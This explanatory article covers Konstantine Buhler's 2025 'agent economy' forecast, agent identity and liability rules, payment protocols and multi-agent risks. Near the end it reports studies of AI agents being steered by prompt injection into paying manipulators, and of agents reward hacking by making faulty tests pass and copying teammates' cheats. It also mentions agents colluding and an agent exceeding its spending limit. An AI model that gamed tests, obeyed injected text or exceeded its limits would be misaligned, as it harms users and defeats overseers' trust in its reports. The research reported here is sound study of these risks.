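# Konstantine Buhler's agent economy and AI safety concerns about autonomous agents

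## The agent economy Buhler described in May 2025

In May 2025, Konstantine Buhler, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, described a future "agent economy", a network in which AI agents, alongside people, transfer resources, make transactions and keep track of whom to trust. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as using software or making payments, rather than only answering questions. Buhler presented the agent economy as a business opportunity with some engineering problems still to solve. Researchers in AI safety and governance ask who is responsible when such agents do harm, and whether people can still stop thousands of them that deal with one another.

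A chatbot asked about flights to Lisbon returns a list, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, pick a flight, pay for it and enter it in a calendar. In an agent, a language model receives the goal and proposes an action, then ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. Agents vary widely in how much they do without a person, and definitions of the term vary too. Fortune's *Agentic AI moves beyond hype* (2025) defines agents as systems that act toward goals with little or no human intervention. In *The Seven Kinds of AI Agents*, the reporter Aaron Holmes requires only that a system handle multistep tasks without someone steering it the whole time. He adds that businesses now use the word "agent" so freely that it can seem to mean everything or nothing.

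### Why an investor makes such forecasts

Venture capital firms make money only if some of the young companies they fund grow large, which takes years, so their partners have to bet on markets that do not exist yet. Publishing those bets also tells founders what kind of company the firm would like to fund. Buhler studied AI at college and in graduate school. His Sequoia Capital profile, *Konstantine Buhler*, lists investments in Dust, which lets companies build their own agents, Rox, which makes agents for sales teams, and XBOW, whose software attacks clients' systems to find security holes before criminals do. He therefore knows these companies firsthand, and his firm gains if businesses come to rely on agents.

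### The essays before the keynote

Parts of the forecast appeared in his earlier writing. Sequoia Capital's index of articles lists an announcement about Rox that he and his colleague Josephine Chen titled "Every Seller Needs an Agent Swarm". It predates all of his 2025 essays. Sequoia Capital published *The Stochastic Mindset* in January 2025. Buhler took the phrase from Gabriel Hubert, a co-founder of Dust, who had used it on Sequoia's podcast. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. For most of computing history, a program given the same input returned the same output. A language model usually draws each word from a probability distribution, so its answer to the same question can vary.

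Buhler described a move from little leverage on a task and full certainty about the result to full leverage and far less certainty, which he likened to the difference between doing a job and delegating it. He claimed that workers would have to get used to this change and would gain by it. He called guardrails a central problem in making agents reliable, but in the same sentence he called agents' unpredictability a feature as well as a bug. To support calling it a feature, he cited a study of Go players, whose moves became more novel after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. That study concerns people learning from a machine at a board game, where an odd move can at most lose the game, while an odd payment by an agent could do more harm.

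Sequoia Capital's *AI 50* (2025), subtitled "AI Agents Move Beyond Chat", was Buhler's commentary on a list of promising private AI companies. Forbes (2025) published the list on 10 April, with Sequoia and another investor, Meritech Capital, as partners. Buhler wrote that AI had turned from an answer engine into an action engine. His examples included Harvey, whose legal software drafts documents, suggests revisions and helps with negotiations, work normally done by a team of junior lawyers. He concluded that the companies on the list had proved that AI can be trusted with meaningful workloads, and mentioned accuracy and security only briefly, as remaining challenges. The list is weak support for that conclusion because Forbes picks companies for their promise and Buhler has helped with the selection. Forbes said that for the 2026 edition, an algorithm he developed does the first quantitative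 review of nominees.

Sequoia Capital's *The Always-On Economy* followed within weeks, in April or early May. In it, Buhler looked five to seven years ahead and described businesses that never close because AI covers nights and weekends. His first example was the stock market, where electronic market makers (programs that continually quote prices at which they will buy and sell) have replaced traders shouting in pits. This example is the closest his essays come to describing agents that trade with each other. He expected criminals to get better at writing malicious agents, but expected round-the-clock security from companies like XBOW to stay ahead of them. He wrote that firms should keep "human oversight where it matters most". He gave no rule for deciding where that is, though his examples suggest customer calls that a machine cannot settle and judgment on the factory floor.

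### From swarms to an economy

Buhler spoke on 2 May 2025 at AI Ascent, a conference that Sequoia holds in San Francisco. More than 100 founders and researchers attended, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025* (2025). He shared the opening keynote with two other partners. Pat Grady spoke on the size of the market, Sonya Huang reviewed the state of the technology, and Buhler looked ahead to the agent economy and the technologies it would need. Sequoia Capital posted the video, *AI's Trillion-Dollar Opportunity* (2025), five days later.

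Several written summaries agree on the outline of his talk. Ryuta Hamamoto's article in *AI at the Frontier* (2026) covers Buhler's part most fully. Others are ProductGeeks' newsletter *Nature doesn't like vacuum* and Coconote's automatically generated notes, *AI Market and Future Outlook* (2025). Because Coconote's notes are automatic and Hamamoto had help from AI in writing his article, these summaries are better evidence for the steps of the argument than for Buhler's exact words. *The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future* (2025) has the most quotations but is much less reliable. It attributes Grady's market estimate to Buhler and dates the launch of a protocol Buhler mentioned in the talk to six months afterward.

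Buhler described agents developing in stages. At the previous year's conference, the subject had been agents that were just beginning to form into businesses. By 2025, companies were running several agents together on one job, which Buhler called a swarm. He expected swarms to mature into an economy in the middle to long term, which Hamamoto puts at five to ten years. Agents in that economy would exchange money and goods as well as the information that swarm members already exchange, and they would have to judge whether the agents they deal with are reliable.

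A restaurant's agent that buys fish from a wholesaler's agent must find a seller, confirm the seller's identity, agree on a price, pay, and record whether the fish arrived fresh. Most of these steps, including payment, are unnecessary when one company owns all the agents in a swarm.

The economic case for markets like this starts with the effort that communication takes. A household that might find cheaper insurance has to describe its house and past claims to every new insurer, and many households never bother. Online forms and telephone menus save insurers money largely by moving the work to the customer. If the household has an agent that holds these details, and each insurer has an agent that can answer questions, asking twenty insurers takes little more effort than asking one. The household can then consider more sellers and switch more easily. Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia, which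 charge fees partly for standardising how buyers and sellers meet, would lose some of their power over both.

They might not lose much of it, because platforms also vet sellers and settle disputes, and somebody would still have to do that. Large technology firms could let their agents deal only with approved partners, much as they run app stores now. An open network, where any agent can trade with any other, would spread the gains more widely, but it would depend more on ways of finding and trusting strangers.

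### Three technical conditions

The first was persistent identity, by which Buhler meant that an agent keeps the same personality over time and remembers the people it deals with. ProductGeeks reports both parts and adds that true memory remained a major challenge. Fighter's World, in *Key Takeaways from Sequoia AI Ascent 2025*, lists the partial remedies of the time. Developers can store past conversations in a database, search it for passages related in meaning to the current request and add those to the model's input, though the agent then "remembers" only what the search finds. They can also use models that accept longer inputs. With either method, the underlying model learns nothing from the customer.

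A stable identity matters commercially because it lets buyers avoid sellers who have cheated them. Suppose the fish wholesaler earns $50 on each honest delivery and could gain $500 by passing off spoiled fish once. If the restaurant's agent recognises the wholesaler afterwards and buys elsewhere, ten lost deliveries cancel the gain. If the wholesaler can return the next morning under a new name, it can keep the $500 and continue selling to the restaurant.

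The economic case makes the condition harder to meet. The easier it is to switch sellers, the less often an agent will deal with the same one, and the less useful its own memory of them will be. It would have to rely on other agents' experience with a seller, so agents that have never dealt with each other would need a way to share reputations that is hard to fake. Governance writers mostly use "identity" to mean a verifiable record that links an agent to the people answerable for it, and an agent with a perfect memory could still lack such a record.

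The second condition was a set of seamless communication protocols, which Buhler compared to TCP/IP, the rules that internet traffic follows. IP gives each machine an address and moves small packets of data toward it. TCP numbers the packets, has missing ones resent and puts them in order. Machines that follow these rules can exchange data regardless of who built them, and most of the internet's growth has depended on this. Buhler wanted agents to have similar protocols for information, value and trust.

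TCP/IP carries only the first of these. It delivers a fraudulent invoice as reliably as an honest one, and engineers had to add encryption, certificates and card payments on top before people could shop online. The comparison shows the benefit of a common standard, but it is less useful for judging the difficulty, because the internet's designers left to others the parts that Buhler's economy needs most.

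His example of progress was the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Someone who runs a tool, such as a calendar or a stock database, sets up a program called a server, which publishes a list of what the tool can do and what inputs it takes. The AI application reads the list and passes it to the model. When the model picks an action, the application sends a request in the standard format, and the server carries out the action and returns the result.

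Connecting ten applications to twenty tools could require up to 200 separate connectors. A shared standard reduces that to 30, one for each application and each tool. But MCP mainly connects an agent to its tools. It lets the restaurant's agent read the stock database and place an order, but it doesn't establish whether the wholesaler is honest. A few weeks before the keynote, Google introduced a separate protocol, Agent2Agent, for messages between agents.

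Buhler was not the only one to compare agent infrastructure to the internet. At a November 2025 session listed as MIT Technology Review's *The Dawn of the Agent Economy* (2025), Ramesh Raskar presented an MIT Media Lab project to build a version of DNS, the directory that turns website names into addresses, for agents. The van der Schaar Lab, a machine-learning research group, also models its proposed agent network on the internet's layered protocols. Its design includes a governance layer for accountability and legal compliance, which the summaries of Buhler's talk do not list among his conditions.

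Buhler's third condition was security and trust. People who do business face to face can judge one another, but an agent can't see the origin or intentions of the other agents it meets. Buhler therefore thought security would matter far more in an agent economy than in ordinary trade, and he expected a large industry to grow around it. He invests in security companies, so the problem is also a business opportunity for him, and he returned to the subject in later remarks. The summaries include no specific mechanism for providing this security, and they don't cover who would compensate the restaurant if the mechanism failed. In the same keynote, Grady advised founders to "go at maximum velocity, all of the time".

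### More leverage, less certainty

Buhler also asked for two changes of mindset. One was the stochastic mindset of his January essay, by which he meant accepting that AI outputs vary and managing the resulting uncertainty. Fighter's World gives the example of an AI that, unlike an ordinary database, recalls a stored value differently each time. The other was a management mindset, in which someone directing agents must know what they can and cannot do, give clear instructions and offer feedback, much as a manager does with staff.

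Hamamoto quotes him summing up the result as "way more leverage with significantly less certainty". Leverage here means how much one person can get done. Speakers at the previous year's event had predicted the extreme case, a "one-person unicorn", which is a company worth a billion dollars with a single employee. Buhler acknowledged that none had appeared yet, but said companies were growing faster with fewer people than ever before.

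Even a small loss of certainty adds up over many purchases. Suppose the restaurant's agent gets each purchase right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one purchase doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in the next. The chance of getting two in a row right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. For 69 in a row, the chance is just below one half, and for 100 it is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

More reliable agents help a great deal. An agent that gets 99.9% of purchases right has about a 90% chance of making 100 purchases without an error. Supervision can raise an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.9% if a checker catches and corrects nine in ten mistakes before payment. But a business that wants to be 99% sure of 100 flawless purchases needs an error rate of about one in ten thousand.

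Agents' mistakes may not be independent, because many agents run on the same few models and an input that misleads one may mislead them all at once. In the extreme case, where 100 purchases succeed or fail together, the chance of a clean record rises to 99%, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail. Although the average number of failures is the same, a firm that budgets for one bad delivery in a hundred may not survive a hundred at once.

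In the January essay, Buhler treated AI output as drafts and suggestions that a worker reads and corrects. But in the keynote's agent economy, the output can be a completed transaction, which somebody has to undo if it was wrong. The comparison with management also assumes the contracts, wages and laws that help make delegation to human employees work.

Hamamoto, ProductGeeks and Coconote all report that Buhler described a world where humans and agents collaborate, not one without humans. The phrase "minimal human oversight" is the wording of *The Speech That Redefined AI's Economic Future*, not a quotation from Buhler. Collaboration could, however, mean anything from a person approving every payment to a person reading a monthly report. Hamamoto also describes a longer-term vision in which agents and processes join into large collectives that resemble neural networks, though it is hard to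 say where a manager would fit in one. These collectives would remake individual work, companies and the economy.

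## Who answers for an agent: identity and liability, 2025 to 2026

Buhler wanted agents to have a persistent identity, while the governance writers use "identity" to mean a link to somebody answerable. A restaurant's buying agent could have the first kind, remembering five years of deliveries, but lack the second, leaving an unpaid wholesaler with nobody to sue. An agent that exists for ten minutes to book a delivery van has no lasting memory, but it can carry a verified record of the company that launched it.

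In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), engineers who work on traceability, assume that many agents will be short-lived and will not build long-term reputations. They attach trust to the companies that run the agents instead. Under their scheme, the restaurant would need to remember the wholesaler, but it would hardly matter which agent took the order.

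### Proposals for tracing agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues argued that training agents to behave well would not be enough. They compared training to driving lessons, which make roads safer but do not replace traffic lights and number plates. For agents, the equivalent of lights and plates is "agent infrastructure", shared systems outside the agent that affect what it can do and what happens afterwards. This infrastructure would attribute actions to somebody, shape agents' interactions, and detect and remedy harm.

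Attribution starts with identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, along with facts such as who is responsible for it and which tools it can use. Each copy gets its own ID because two customers can run the same model for different purposes. An ID could also link an agent to the sub-agents it creates, so that splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces would not hide its origin.

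An ID can also carry certificates about how an agent behaves, but these are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because the seal was most valuable to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways.

They suggest shaping interactions through separate channels for agents' traffic, points where a person can step in, and devices such as escrow that hold both sides to a deal. Their remedies are incident reports and "rollbacks", which void or reverse an agent's action. Rollbacks can reverse a bank payment but not an injury, and merchants may resist a system in which any sale could be reversed.

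*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), from September, discusses the legal institutions. Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the infrastructure paper, and the economist Andrew Koh point out that legal identity is an invention. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames partly to collect taxes, and companies today must register before they can sue or be sued in a state's courts. Agents have no such system yet, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to build one.

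One proposal is to register every contract-making agent to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. But few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Similarly, human agents can generally bind their employers only when acting within their authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" sets almost no limits on an AI agent's authority, and users may have no reliable way to enforce limits.

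Under legal personhood, modeled on the corporation, an agent could be sued in its own name, but a judgment against it would be worthless unless the agent had assets that a court could seize. Registration has a similar weakness, since an agent ID could tell a victim whom to sue, but the defendant might be a shell company with no money to pay.

Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's bad record should last. Buyers need records to avoid cheats, but a permanent blacklist could punish an agent for a single accident, and a record that agents can erase or fake would not protect anyone.

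The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, takes a more technical approach. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (second version, February 2026), proposes tools that let agents make contracts with each other securely and "without intermediaries". "Contract" here includes security protocols as well as legal agreements. An agent would turn its user's loose wishes into a precise policy, negotiate a joint policy with the other side's agent, choose or design a protocol to enforce it, and report back in a form the user can check. For example, two companies discussing a merger could share files under a protocol that proves the other side later deleted them.

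ARIA believes that work on coordination can begin even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for a spending limit, which a payment system can enforce even if the agent reasons badly. It is less plausible for the first step, because a protocol that perfectly enforces a misunderstood wish still gives the user the wrong result. Removing intermediaries also removes the banks and platforms that now reverse payments and hear complaints. ARIA's thesis lists several concerns, including that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people. ARIA plans to test agents against hostile opponents in a public "Arena". It first scheduled the Arena for the third quarter of 2026, but its *Scaling Trust* web page now gives an opening date of early 2027.

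### What existed by December 2026

Payment authorisation has moved fastest. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on "mandates", digitally signed statements of what a user permits. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If not, they sign limits in advance. The signing screen runs on ordinary code because a language model could misstate what the user is signing. The agent later fills a basket and signs it with its own cryptographic key.

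Under the *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specification, the merchant must check the basket against the limits on what the agent may buy, and the company that supplies the payment credential must check the limits on payment. Both checks must run in ordinary code. The agent then receives signed receipts, and the credential supplier also receives the payment receipt. Together these documents show what each party saw and approved. The specification does not define how to use them to resolve a dispute, and it does not yet cover an agent that passes its permission on to another agent.

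Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, as it announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. The alliance has one working group on how users delegate actions to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and another on payments, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa. Mastercard contributed a compatible system called Verifiable Intent, which PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

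Agents are already spending money. Emerging Payments Association Asia's *Asia Pacific's Payments Industry Moves to Write Global Rulebook* (2026), a press release, reports that Alipay's AI payment service handled more than 120 million transactions in one week of February and that HSBC and Mastercard piloted purchases between businesses in May. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November, but a person must still approve every purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) expects that safeguard to disappear, because an agent that asks every time does little more than speed up checkout.

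General standards for agent identity are less advanced. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The aim, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is to adapt existing login standards so that investigators can trace an action to the person who delegated it. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reported in November that the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. By then NIST had got as far as design principles, which Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) discusses.

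Duda and colleagues have submitted a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols. It is a working draft, which anyone may submit, and it expires on 28 December 2026 unless its writers renew it. The proposal derives an agent's identifier from a public cryptographic key. The agent proves the identifier is its own by using the matching private key, which it never reveals. A domain name then connects the agent to a company people recognise. The draft separates this proof of identity from any reason to trust the agent, because a swindler can also hold a valid key.

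Tools for remedying harm lag behind all of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour less mature. *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, a white paper from the American Arbitration Association, which would handle many such disputes, likewise argues that payments are only one layer of commerce. Wagman's explanation for the gap is convincing. Companies agree on a common payment format because they all gain from it, but each would prefer that somebody else bear any loss.

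### A $500 limit and a $4,000 order

Suppose a small manufacturer tells its agent to buy packaging and spend no more than $500. A supplier's agent offers a steep discount on a year's supply. The manufacturer's agent accepts, committing the firm to pay $4,000 in thirty days.

An agent ID would show which copy of the agent placed the order and that the manufacturer stands behind it, but not the spending limit. The supplier's log would show that the two agents agreed on $4,000, and a receipt would show any payment already made. The $500 limit would be in the firm's own chat history. All of these records could be accurate and still fail to connect the order to the task. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look. Many online services let software in with an access token,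 which the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid token but can't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune notes that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction through every company's system to the result.

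A signed mandate comes closer, because it lets others check the $500 limit. If the part of the mandate sent to the payment side includes the limit, the credential provider would refuse a $4,000 charge. But if the boxes were sold on credit, the seller might already have shipped them. A limit on the size of each order would also allow eight orders of $500, which total $4,000. AP2 forbids an agent to use the same advance permission for several purchases, but it relies on the agent to follow that rule, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful payment provider would therefore keep its own running total.

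### Whether the contract binds the firm

The manufacturer can't get out of the order merely because no human saw it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly every US state, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

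The manufacturer and the supplier would fight over that proviso. The drafters of the 1999 act saw such software as a tool, and people generally answer for what their tools do. On this view, the $500 limit is a private setting and the firm owes the money. The law on human agents is more favorable to the firm. An employee who buys without permission binds the employer only if the employer's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the employee had that permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would have to apply this rule by analogy, and courts have rarely had to do so with agents that negotiate.

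The result would probably depend on what the supplier knew. If the supplier's system received a mandate stating the $500 limit, the supplier could hardly claim to have relied on the agent's authority to spend $4,000. If the agent came with the firm's general purchasing credentials, and the firm had paid for earlier orders of $3,000, the supplier would have a strong case. A court might also release the firm from an order that was obviously a mistake, such as ten thousand boxes for a firm that usually buys fifty. The 1999 act's special rule for errors protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software, so neither a firm nor a consumer could readily use it after their own agent overspent.

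*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited on liability for agents. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case makes it harder for a business to deny responsibility for its software. In the packaging example, it would help the manufacturer most if the supplier's agent had wrongly promised free returns. But the case concerned careless misinformation given to a consumer, not an agent that spent too much, and the small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind courts.

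### Who bears the loss

The loss is usually less than the order's $4,000 price. If the manufacturer keeps the boxes and they are worth $3,000 to it, it loses $1,000. If it cancels before delivery and the supplier resells them for $3,600, the supplier can claim roughly $400 plus expenses. The manufacturer initially bears the loss if the contract is binding; otherwise, the supplier bears the cost of the failed order.

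The firm might then seek compensation from its agent's developer, first under their contract, but software companies commonly limit their liability for business losses. In a similar case in Europe, the law would add little. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for both companies and individuals to prove that someone's fault in developing or using an AI system had caused harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

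The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and is due to apply from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and it makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, as well as property and data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if a defective agent overheated the boiler and burned down the house, but not if it overspent on a holiday. The manufacturer could not claim for its packaging.

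The payment provider is a natural party to pursue for the loss if it received a signed $500 limit and let a larger charge through. But AP2 specifies the check without assigning liability when someone skips it, so who pays would depend on the provider's contracts and the payment network's rules. If the limit was only in the agent's chat history, the provider had no way to check the charge against it.

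Consumers have more protection than businesses when they dispute payments, but it is uneven. US law on electronic transfers protects accounts held for personal or household purposes, not business accounts like the manufacturer's. It mainly covers unauthorised transfers, and someone who willingly gave an agent access may struggle to argue that its purchases were unauthorised. Shoppers' grounds for a dispute also differ between credit and debit cards, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes. In the same report, an enforcement attorney from New York argues that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard, according to Emerging Payments Association Asia.

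Wagman suggests deciding in advance that whoever could have prevented a loss at the lowest cost must bear it. The card industry did something like this when it introduced chips. Whichever side had not adopted the technology had to absorb certain fraud losses, so both had a reason to upgrade. In the packaging case, the cheapest safeguard is a line of code that compares 4,000 with 500. A supplier or payment provider that received the limit could have run that check. Otherwise, the developer could have built it into the agent, and the firm could have bought an agent that had it.

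Her rule is harder to apply to bad judgment than to bad arithmetic. In her example, an agent stays within a $5,000 holiday budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. It might take a long time to establish whether the user's instructions were vague or the model made a mistake. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) describes a protocol meant to avoid such disputes by recording the terms an agent accepts and pausing riskier choices until a person approves them. That works as long as someone can define a risky choice beforehand and the pauses are rare enough that people still read the approval requests.

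### Privacy and deterrence

Identifying agents has drawbacks even when it works. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use IDs to find valuable agents and learn which services those agents visit. Chan and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary hold the identity and reveal it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. This protects people from casual snooping, but hackers and governments will want access to the intermediary's records.

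A supplier's agent that can see the $500 limit has little reason to quote $350. AP2 reduces this risk by having the shopping agent disclose only the limits each check needs, so the payment side could enforce a budget that the seller never sees. But the manufacturer's best defence against a $4,000 contract was that the supplier knew about the limit, so a buyer who hides its budget to get a better price may give up some legal protection.

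Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The objection is that this may drive useful agents off the market. Suppose a developer earns ten cents on each purchase, one purchase in a hundred goes wrong, and the average mistake costs $20. The developer can expect to pay twenty cents per purchase in damages, so it must charge more, improve the agent or stop offering it. If users gain a dollar from each purchase, they will pay the higher price and the agent will stay on the market. If they gain only five cents, they won't, but in that case the agent was doing more harm than good.

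Strict liability deters useful agents when developers have to pay for losses that others could have avoided more cheaply, not simply because it makes agents more expensive. Users with full protection have less reason to write clear instructions or check an order. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about making it too easy to reverse an agent's actions, and suggest insurance with deductibles, which would leave the user with the first part of each loss. Developers who give their models away are harder to fit into the scheme, because they have no price to raise and often can't see who is using the model or for what.

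## Oversight of many agents and human control, 2025 to 2026

Liability law can deal with one packaging order that broke its spending limit, but it offers less help if thousands of households' agents move savings out of the same bank on the same afternoon. The bank could fail even though each agent did what its owner asked. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name a bank run as one possible result of "hyper-switching", in which assistants constantly search for and switch to better offers. The same easy switching could save households money on insurance.

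### Why safe agents need not make a safe group

Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that an agent acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Even perfectly aligned agents can still fail when their principals want different things, or want the same thing but pursue it in incompatible ways. The resulting failures are miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

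Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Each model followed the rule it had been taught, and together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Such failures should become rarer as agents get better at telling each other their plans, provided they have time to do so.

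Conflict is harder to fix because the agents' interests differ. An assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and later cancel all but one, which suits its user but not the restaurants or other diners. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested prevented the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. More capable agents would not necessarily do better, since they may be better at taking more than their share.

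Collusion is cooperation that harms someone else, usually the customer. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt software that adjusts prices automatically. Stations that adopted it raised their margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. The programs didn't need instructions to collude, because each could learn from experience that undercutting a rival was unprofitable. A restaurant gains little from having its agent ask twenty wholesalers for a price if the wholesalers' agents have all learned not to undercut each other.

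### Counterparties that people cannot interpret

A supervisor could read every message between two agents and still not know why one of them acted as it did. Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, examines this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's annual Jackson Hole symposium. Economists have long studied deals in which one side knows more than the other. For example, a wholesaler may know that a fish is three days old when the restaurant does not. But both understand what "three days old" means, so an inspection or a guarantee can solve the problem.

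Brunnermeier is concerned about "asymmetric understanding". An AI agent has learned from a vast body of human writing and can predict fairly well how people will respond. But people may have no concepts that describe how the agent makes its decisions, so an inspector would not know what to look for. This makes auditing and contracts less effective, because both depend on the two sides being able to describe the same behaviour.

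His main example comes from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which Buhler's January essay also mentioned. Expert commentators first took AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move in the second game for a mistake, and its value became clear only later. A supervisor with a veto would probably have blocked the move, and would have been just as puzzled by a real blunder.

The experts did eventually understand the Go move, which ended the asymmetry. The match therefore supports only the claim that people may not interpret such an agent in time, which is weaker than Brunnermeier's claim in his introduction that they could not do so "even in principle". He calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks AI's advantages in finance probably outweigh the risks.

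### A simulated marketplace

Researchers at Microsoft have tested something close to Buhler's economy. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer had an agent that searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid. An order succeeded only if it included everything the customer had asked for. The customer then gained twice the usual price of the goods, minus the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $18 for a meal that usually costs $20 gained $22 if the order met every request, but lost $18 if the restaurant lacked the requested parking.

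When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result, so these models could gather details and choose well. When the agents had to search for themselves, these two and several other models also beat simple rules, such as picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

Customers' total gains fell when the agents' search returned a hundred businesses instead of three. The drop was 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. This casts doubt on the idea that an agent will compare twenty insurers as easily as one.

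The agents also favoured whoever answered first. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and third offers hardly ever won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at ten to thirty times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. In such a market, a fish wholesaler would gain more by answering faster than by selling fresher fish. A marketplace could probably remove much of this bias by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order.

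Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. Prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the manipulator. Hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked one of its AI tools during the theft, according to Binance's investigation. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hackers' other steps needed no AI.

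The simulated market had no ratings, refunds or repeat customers. A real seller that cheated would lose business, so the experiment may overstate how well manipulation works. But the simulated sellers also could not learn that speed wins sales or improve their tricks, and sellers who did so would make a real market worse. The models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

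### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents learn it from each other. The agents received programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

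Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. An "agent" is one working session of a model, counted again in each round. About 16,000 of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

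Other models differed. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the Opus 5.5 result may not hold for other Claude models.

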